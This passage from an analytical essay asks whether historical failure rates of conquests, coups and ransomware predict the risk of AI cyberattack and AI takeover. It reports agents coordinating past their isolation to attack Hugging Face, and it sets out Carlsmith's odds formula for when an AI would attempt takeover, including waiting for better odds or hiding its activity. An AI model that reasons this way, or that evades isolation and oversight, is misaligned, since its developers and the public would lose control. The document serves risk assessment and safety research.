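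The second method is also inconsistent about what counts as one actor. Some of its figures come from LockBit, the ransomware group whose records the police obtained, and work out at about three victims per affiliate per year. Murray and colleagues treat this as a figure for one person, but elsewhere in the same baseline an affiliate is a whole gang. If a gang's total is three or four successes a year, the same reasoning gives about 35 attempts per gang, not 350. Court cases against two LockBit affiliates support a figure of four to six per person, although the people prosecutors charge may be unusually successful.

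They also found a claim of 493 million ransomware attempts in 2022, or about 160,000 for each of the roughly 3,000 people they think are involved. They reasonably suspected that figures this high count every phishing email or scan. In their own model, an attempt begins when a gang uses an attack program against a system it already knows is vulnerable.

These uncertainties matter more for the success rate than for the total harm. A gang that makes 200 attempts a year with a 6.4% chance of success will have about 13 successes, and so will one that makes 2,000 attempts with a 0.64% chance. Murray and colleagues checked their baseline by scaling its ransoms up to the whole criminal industry. They got about $600 million a year, fairly close to the $813 million that victims reportedly paid in 2024. Both gangs would pass that check, because it uses only successes.

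The two versions set very different limits on how much AI could help. If 6.4% of attempts already succeed, a perfect AI could multiply the number of successes by at most 16 without more attempts. If only 0.64% succeed, it could multiply them by up to 156. The missing failures therefore matter most for the question the model is meant to answer.

The model omits some failures because of how it divides up an attack. Murray and colleagues give preparation, such as finding a vulnerable firm and obtaining a program to attack it, a 100% chance of success. They count a gang that fails at this stage as having made fewer attempts. This leaves the total harm unchanged, but the 6.4% success rate then applies only to gangs that were ready to attack. If half of all planned attacks collapsed during preparation, the success rate per plan would be 3.2%.

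Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their data still over-represent successes, because attackers seldom reveal their failures, and that victims don't report every attack. Even their estimate of the harm per successful attack is probably too high, because some of the cost figures come from a survey that asked firms about their most significant ransomware attack.

The model also works poorly for attacks that nobody attempts yet. If no amateurs currently attack uranium plants, the baseline numbers of actors and attempts are zero, and multiplying them by any amount of help from AI still gives zero. An analyst would have to guess how many amateurs would start trying once AI made it feasible. Murray and colleagues describe this as a different problem from estimating a change in an existing crime. The same problem would arise with AI takeover, since no AI has made an attempt that could serve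 as a baseline.

### Estimating the effect of AI

To estimate how AI changes the baseline, Murray and colleagues asked cybersecurity experts to imagine attackers with AI that could solve particular test problems. Nine of the 43 experts they approached took part. These nine gave estimates, then revised them after a workshop discussion, but only for the scenario about ransomware against small firms. For the other eight scenarios, Murray and colleagues used an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to play five different experts.

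The human experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about the chance that a step would succeed. This may be partly because a chance can't exceed 100%, while a quantity has no upper limit. The simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the humans' on average, but their quantity estimates were up to 70% lower. So people and AI agreed least about the number of attackers and attempts, which make up the denominator of a success rate.

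Survivorship bias can also enter through the test problems. One of the two sets used, Cybench, consists of 40 tasks from hacking competitions and rates each task's difficulty by how long the fastest human team took. That team is the most extreme success among all who tried. If 500 teams attempted one task and 20 attempted an equally hard one, the first task would probably have a faster best time and look easier. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that this measure reflects the fastest team rather than the average one.

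They recommend against using their exact numbers to make decisions for now. Their comparisons also use AI from 2025, which was much weaker at hacking than the best models of late 2026. The exercise is useful mainly because critics can see each assumption and replace it. Someone who thinks a gang makes 35 attempts a year can use that number instead and recalculate the total, which they couldn't do with the words "substantial chance".

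Jackson and colleagues propose setting thresholds with a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked variables in which new evidence about one changes the probabilities of the others. The SaferAI model is a simple network of this kind, with numbers already filled in. Jackson and colleagues put more emphasis on updating, so that an analyst could add each new test result or incident and see how close the risk is to a threshold. Where data are scarce, the analyst would count an expert's opinion as a certain number of past cases, much like the imaginary successes and failures used to estimate a rate from a small sample.

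A network can take failures into account, but only if someone enters them. Suppose an expert thinks that 5% of attacks of a certain kind succeed, and the analyst counts this opinion as 100 attempts with five successes. News reports then describe 20 successful attacks. If the analyst adds only those, the estimate rises to 25 in 120, or 21%. If another 380 attacks failed and went unreported, the correct estimate would be 25 in 500, or still 5%. Frequently updating the estimate from incident reports could therefore make it steadily worse, unless the network also includes the chance that a failure gets reported.

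### Testing the AI itself

Researchers who run a trial know how many attempts it included. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that the model tries to take over by itself.

One range, The Last Ones, imitates a 32-step attack on a small company's network. Human professionals typically need about 20 hours to complete it, according to Blockport's *Claude Mythos completes simulated attack, solves 73% of CTFs*. Another, Cooling Tower, imitates an industrial control system. AISI's hardest range so far, Zero Energy, has stronger security, and its designers didn't plant a way in. The table shows results from 2026. The last column gives a 95% confidence interval for the true success rate under the same conditions.

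| Model | Range | Successes | Completed runs | Plausible success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | The Last Ones | 3 | 10 | 7–65% |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 | 10 | 7–65% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | The Last Ones | 6 | 10 | 26–88% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | Cooling Tower | 3 | 10 | 7–65% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 | 11 | 72–100% |
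| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 | 12 | 74–100% |

The figures for GPT-5.5 and the later version of Mythos come from *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. The rates are rough because there were so few runs. If the two versions of Mythos were equally good, the later one would still beat the earlier one by at least this much about 18% of the time.

The results on Zero Energy are clearer. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every attempt. Luck alone can't plausibly explain a change from no successes to 23 in 23 completed runs.

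Trials also record how far each failed attempt got, which histories of conquests and coups seldom do. The first version of Mythos completed an average of 22 steps out of 32. If the steps were equally hard and independent, a model that finished 30% of its runs would succeed at each step about 96% of the time, and one that finished 60% would succeed about 98% of the time. A small improvement in reliability at each step can therefore double the success rate of a long attack, and someone who looked only at completed attacks would have little warning of it.

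### Unfinished runs and missing defenders

AISI describes the Zero Energy results as covering "every completed run", which leaves open what happened to the others. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra had one more run, its twelfth, which an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped. Leaving that run out is reasonable, and counting it as a failure would lower the success rate only to 92%.

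Leaving out unfinished runs could matter more in larger trials. A technical fault is more likely to interrupt a long run than a short one, and a struggling model will often take longer. The completed runs would then be better than average, even though the faults had nothing to do with the model. If a run stops because the model runs out of time or budget, researchers should count it as a failure.

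The test conditions rule out some failures. AISI says its ranges lack features of well-defended networks, such as active defenders and penalties for setting off alerts. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that Zero Energy had no security team watching and that a setup error gave the model a head start. AISI also switched off the safeguards that normally limit what the model will do.

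If defenders had a 20% chance of noticing and stopping the intruder in each hour, a five-hour attack that otherwise always worked would succeed only about a third of the time. The real effect could be smaller, because a model that knew it had to avoid detection might behave more quietly, but these trials can't show how much smaller. Despite this uncertainty, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre says organisations must reassess their resilience now, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

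All 12 of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs were also against the same network. They show how reliably the model can beat Zero Energy, but they are much weaker evidence of what share of real companies it could break into. To estimate that, researchers would need to test it on many networks, chosen without regard to how easy they are to attack.

Summaries of repeated attempts can also hide failures. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking abilities, reports that the model solved 20 of 22 short challenges at least once. A model with a 10% chance of solving a challenge on each try has about a 65% chance of solving it at least once in ten tries. Irregular's average success rates are more informative. In one set of tests on real software and hardware, GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 63% of easy challenges, 30% of medium ones and 39% of hard ones, and solved none in the highest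 category.

Another AISI measure does include a success rate. It estimates the length of the hacking tasks that AI can complete with 50% or 80% reliability, based on how long they would take human experts. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that in February 2026 AISI estimated the length at 80% reliability had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024. This measure is close to a proper capability threshold because it specifies both how hard the task is and how often the AI succeeds. But AISI warns that AI struggles with some tasks that people do quickly and easily completes others that people find hard. Two tasks that take an expert the same time may therefore differ greatly in difficulty for an AI.

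## Is a low human success rate reassuring about AI?

A low human success rate is reassuring only if AI systems get few tries, or if whatever stopped most humans would stop them too. Someone who argues from Cortés could accept every failure in the historical record and still consider AI a threat. Even if 99 attempts in 100 fail, hundreds of attempts are dangerous, especially if nobody can undo a success.

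### Repeated attempts

If each attempt has the same chance of success, p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each attempt has a chance p of succeeding, the chance that all n attempts fail is (1 − p)^n. When p is 1%, the chance of at least one success is 63% in 100 attempts and 95% in 300.

A capability threshold should therefore account for the number of tries. Suppose a government wants to keep the total risk of a disaster below 1%. With only one try, it can tolerate an attacker with a 1% chance of success, but with 100 tries, each must have a chance of about 0.01% or less. In the luck model with its bar at 3, going from one try to 100 lowers the capability worth worrying about from 0.67, which one actor in four exceeds, to −0.72, which three in four exceed.

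The matching human figure is the share of targets that eventually fell, not the share of attempts that succeeded. By 1546, for example, the Spanish had won 60% of the territories they targeted, although only 35% of their attempts had succeeded.

### When one obstacle stops every attempt

The formula can greatly overstate the danger if the attempts aren't independent. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a certain kind of attack can work, in which case each try has a one-in-ten chance of success, and a 90% chance that it can't work at all. The average chance per try is still 1%, but 100 tries give only about a 10% chance of at least one success.

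| Tries | Chance of at least one success, independent tries | Chance if the attack may be impossible |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 10% | 7% |
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 300 | 95% | 10% |

In both columns, 100 tries produce one success on average, but in the right-hand column they produce either about ten successes or none. This difference has little effect on the average damage from a harm people can repair, such as a stolen database, but it cuts the risk of an irreversible takeover from 63% to 10%.

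Failures are also more informative when the attack may be impossible. If there is a 10% chance that an attack can work, and each try would then have a 10% chance of success, the first try has a 1% chance overall. After 20 failures in a row, the chance that the attack can work drops to 1.3%, and the next try has only a 0.13% chance of success. If the tries are instead independent and each is known to have a 1% chance, the next one still has a 1% chance after any number of failures.

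*More Bang for the Buck* (2026), a paper on repeated attempts by language models, gives the general formula for the chance of at least one success in k tries. If p is the chance that a single try succeeds, the formula is 1 minus the average of (1 − p)^k over all the values p might have. This chance is never higher than it would be for independent tries that each succeed with the average value of p.

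Attackers can get around a shared obstacle by choosing different targets. Suppose each of 100 countries independently has a 10% chance of being vulnerable, and a try works one time in ten against a vulnerable country and never against the others. One try against each country then gives a 63% chance of at least one success, the same as the simple formula gives for 100 independent tries with a 1% chance each.

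Researchers have seen the effect of uneven odds when AI systems do mathematics. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, analysed many attempts by an older family of language models at 128 problems. On each problem, the chance of failing every time fell exponentially with the number of tries, as the simple formula predicts. The average chance of failure across all the problems fell much more slowly, because the models had only a tiny chance of solving a few of them on each try.

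If every problem had a 50% chance of being solved on each try, about 0.1% of problems would remain unsolved after ten tries. If the chances were instead spread evenly between 0% and 100%, the average would still be 50%, but about 9% would remain unsolved.

### How alike are AI attempts?

Copies of one AI model share knowledge and blind spots, so a plan that rests on a misunderstanding will probably fail for all of them. But their behavior varies, because language models generate text partly at random. Claude Mythos Preview, for instance, succeeded against the same simulated network in some of AISI's runs and failed in others.

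Models from different companies also tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that on one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen at random among the wrong answers. More accurate models shared more errors, even when they were from different companies.

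*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares three companies' models on 568 forecasting questions and finds correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. This probably overstates how alike their judgement is, because all three were forecasting the same events. Even two forecasters who answered "50%" to every question would have perfectly correlated errors.

Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compared the writing of 38 models by checking how well a compression program could shorten each pair's answers together, since answers with more patterns in common compress better. The models also answered ten unrelated sets of test questions, and pairs that wrote more differently tended to share fewer mistakes. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is the maximum, agreement on wrong answers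 averaged 0.17 for the most similar pairs and 0.09 for the least similar.

An attacker could also vary its plans on purpose. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026), Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues dispute some of the evidence that language models all give much the same answers to open-ended questions. They found that changing the prompt reliably made the answers more varied.

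These studies used quizzes, forecasts and short pieces of writing, and AI attacks might resemble one another more or less than those outputs did. Still, given the studies' results, a thousand AI attempts would probably be more dangerous than a single attempt but less dangerous than a thousand independent ones.

Attempts can also be linked because attackers help one another, which makes them more dangerous. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were meant to be isolated found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the agents together achieved things that none could have achieved alone. Counting the attack as 700 separate attempts would therefore be a mistake, and the failure rate of lone hackers would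 be a poor guide to what such a group can do.

### What failures teach each side

The chance of success changes as attackers and defenders learn. Suppose the first try has a 1% chance, and each failure helps the defenders cut the next try's chance by a twentieth. Even with unlimited tries, the attackers have only about an 18% chance of succeeding. If each failure instead raises the next try's chance by a twentieth, the attackers reach a 63% chance of at least one success after 37 tries, compared with 100 tries if the chance stayed at 1%.

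Pizarro had learned from Cortés's conquest of the Aztecs, but the Incas didn't know about it. AI developers should be better placed than the Incas because they can study records of a model's failed takeover attempt, switch the model off and retrain it.

But a developer may fix the wrong thing. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists questions METR wants outside researchers to ask after such incidents, including whether the planned countermeasures would reliably address the causes. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and other AI systems might make further attempts in that time.

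Later attackers may also be harder to catch. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, gives her personal view that future groups of agents could hide their activity better and that companies could paper over the problem. She isn't sure there will be another warning as clear as the Hugging Face attack before it is too late.

Developers also can't recall open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. AISI found in 2025 that these models were 6 to 10 months behind the leading ones, and later found that the gap had narrowed.

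Attackers can also gain a lot by switching to a newer model. In Irregular's tests on real software and hardware, GPT-6 Astra succeeded at least twice as often as the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on easy, medium and hard challenges alike. Suppose attackers get ten tries with each of three successive models, whose chances of success per try are 1%, 2% and 4%. They would have a 51% chance of at least one success, compared with 26% if all 30 tries had a 1% chance. So even a long run of failures by one model is weak evidence that the next will fail.

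### Would an AI act at poor odds?

The number of attempts depends partly on what odds an AI would accept. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith set out a way to think about this in *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (2024). He assumes that the AI can make and carry out plans, cares about their results, and judges its chances reasonably well. Whether it tries to take over then depends on five things:

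- how satisfied it would be with its best option that doesn't involve a takeover
- how much it would value having taken over
- how strongly it objects to what it would have to do along the way, such as lying or killing
- how likely it thinks it is to succeed
- how bad it thinks a failed attempt would be.

We can turn this into a formula like the one for coup plotters. Let S be the value to the AI of a successful takeover, after subtracting whatever it dislikes about the means. Let F be the value of a failed attempt and N the value of its best peaceful option. If N lies between the other two, the AI should try when its chance of success, p, satisfies

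p > (N − F) ÷ (S − F)

Suppose a successful attempt is worth 100 to the AI and a failed one is worth 0. If its best peaceful option is worth 90, an attempt makes sense only when the chance of success is above 90%. If that option is worth 5, a chance just above 5% is enough. An AI that expects its developer to delete it anyway has almost nothing to lose and might act on a one-in-a-thousand chance.

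Carlsmith thinks many arguments that an AI would take over depend heavily on the assumption that it could win very easily and in many ways, so that it would have no reason to fear failure. In an example he takes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, an AI told to make at least one paperclip takes over the world so that it can keep checking that it has made one. If the attempt had even a 1% chance of getting the AI shut down and the paperclip destroyed, the plan would be much less appealing.

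In a 2025 essay, *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?*, Carlsmith compares an AI to an employee who could try to steal $10 million from her company. She has about an even chance of getting away with it, but would have to live on the run. Her decision depends on those odds, how much she likes her job and how wrong she thinks stealing is. Developers could similarly try to improve an AI's peaceful options, or train it to object to deception, without having to make a takeover impossible.

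People disagree about how good the peaceful options would look to an AI. Matthew Barnett replied to Carlsmith that an AI with unusual goals could earn money lawfully and spend it on them. He argued that a violent takeover would use up resources and be risky, and that other AIs might fight back. Another commenter expected an AI's values to overlap so little with ours that it would see almost no value in cooperating. If the commenter is right, an AI might attempt a takeover even with a small chance of success.

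An AI might also wait for better odds. Suppose it has a 5% chance of success today and would have a 50% chance in a year, and cares only about succeeding. Waiting is better if it has more than a 10% chance of still being in use a year from now with the same goals. An AI that expects its developer to replace it soon might therefore act early and probably fail, but it could wait if it expects its successors to share its goals.

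If AIs act at poor odds, the relevant success rate is that of everyone who might have attempted a coup, including those who chose not to. Zhu's results suggest that this rate is roughly 3% to 21%. If AIs wait for a good opportunity, a better comparison is with plotters who did the same, about half of whom succeeded. An AI that waits would also produce no early failures to warn people, so a few years without an attempt wouldn't show that it was incapable of a takeover.

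### Which causes of human failure would stop an AI?

Conquerors and plotters failed for many reasons, and only some of them apply to software.

| Cause of failure | Human example | Would it stop an AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Hunger, disease or getting lost | Narváez in Florida | Not directly, though an AI needs computers and electricity |
| No rich state to conquer | Coronado | No, since it would know its target exists |
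| Someone informs on the plot | Many foiled coups | Less often if it needs few human helpers, but its developer may read its messages |
| The army refuses to join | Mamadou Dia in Senegal | Probably, unless machines have replaced soldiers |
| The defenders are too strong | Afonso at Aden | Yes, if they remain stronger |
| One step in a long plan goes wrong | Most ransomware attacks in SaferAI's model | Yes, but less often as AI becomes more reliable |

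Leaving out human attempts that failed for reasons that wouldn't affect an AI gives the right success rate only if those attempts would otherwise have done as well as the rest. Suppose 5 of 100 attempts succeeded and 60 failed for such reasons. Leaving out the 60 raises the success rate from 5% to 12.5% (5 of 40). But the rate should stay at 5% if all 60 would have failed later for some other reason, and it should be 65% if all of them would have succeeded.

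An AI would also have problems that humans don't. Its developer could switch it off, read its private reasoning or test a thousand copies of it before release, while the governor who wanted to arrest Cortés had no such powers over him. Cortés could also walk into a palace and claim to speak for a king, but an AI without robots would have to get people to do its physical work, and any of them might report it. Jerry Rawlings got a second chance soon after his failed coup, but an AI would not get one if its developer had deleted every copy.

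If problems like these stopped half the attempts that would otherwise succeed, the 12.5% would drop to about 6%, close to the original human rate. Nobody has measured either adjustment, so we can't be sure whether the human rate overstates or understates an AI's chance of success.

### Coups without human supporters

Coup leaders have always needed soldiers to obey them, and soldiers' reluctance to follow illegal orders has been an important check on their power. AI could remove this check even if the person trying to seize power is human. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by the research organisation Forethought, argues that advanced AI could let a head of state, a military official or the leader of an AI company carry out a coup with few or no human supporters.

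Forethought describes three ways in which AI could weaken this check:

1. Governments and armies could replace people with AI systems that openly obey one leader.
2. Someone could secretly train AI systems to serve them, and the army could then deploy those systems without knowing.
3. A small group could have sole access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at hacking, designing weapons or planning.

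A leader might not need to control the whole army, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters kept other forces from intervening.

Plots with fewer people are also easier to keep secret. If a coup needs 20 people and each has a 5% chance of informing on the others, it stays secret only 36% of the time. If it needs only two, it stays secret 90% of the time. If most plots fail because someone talks, AI could more than double their success rate by replacing 18 of the 20 people, even if it didn't improve the strategy.

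AI could also lead more people to try. Forethought suggests that many people might seize power only if they happened to be in a position to do it easily. Officers in a stable democracy rarely attempt coups, partly because they expect other soldiers to stay loyal. If machines replaced those soldiers, the country's history of few coups would no longer be very reassuring.

The argument depends on AI that surpasses the best human experts in areas such as weapons development and strategy, and some scenarios also need robots that can fully replace soldiers. Forethought wrote in April 2025 that AI was far from having these abilities. AI has since become much better at hacking, but hacking alone would give a plotter an army only if the army relied on machines that a hacker could take over.

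### Modern defences

Today's governments are harder targets than the Aztec and Inca empires in some ways. They know that AI systems might attack them, and they can use AI to find and fix flaws in their own computers. An AI's success against undefended test networks is also a poor guide to how it would do against a government, especially since Claude Mythos Preview began AISI's tests with access that a real attacker would first have to gain.

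But modern defences can share a weakness that scattered garrisons couldn't. Suppose ten army units guard a capital, and each has an even chance of resisting a coup. If they decide independently, the chance that none resists is only about 0.1%. If all ten run the same software, and it has an even chance of obeying the plotters, that chance rises to 50%. Human soldiers fall somewhere in between, because each one's choice depends partly on what the others do. Forethought notes that plotters often succeed by making their victory look inevitable.

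Forethought recommends that armies buy AI from several companies and that nobody be able to command enough machines for a coup. Some rulers have similarly split their ground forces, and Powell found that coups succeeded much less often where they had. Using several suppliers may offer less protection than splitting ground forces did, however. In Tieman and Markou's study, even the least similar models shared more mistakes than chance would predict, so an attack that works on one company's system may well work on another's.
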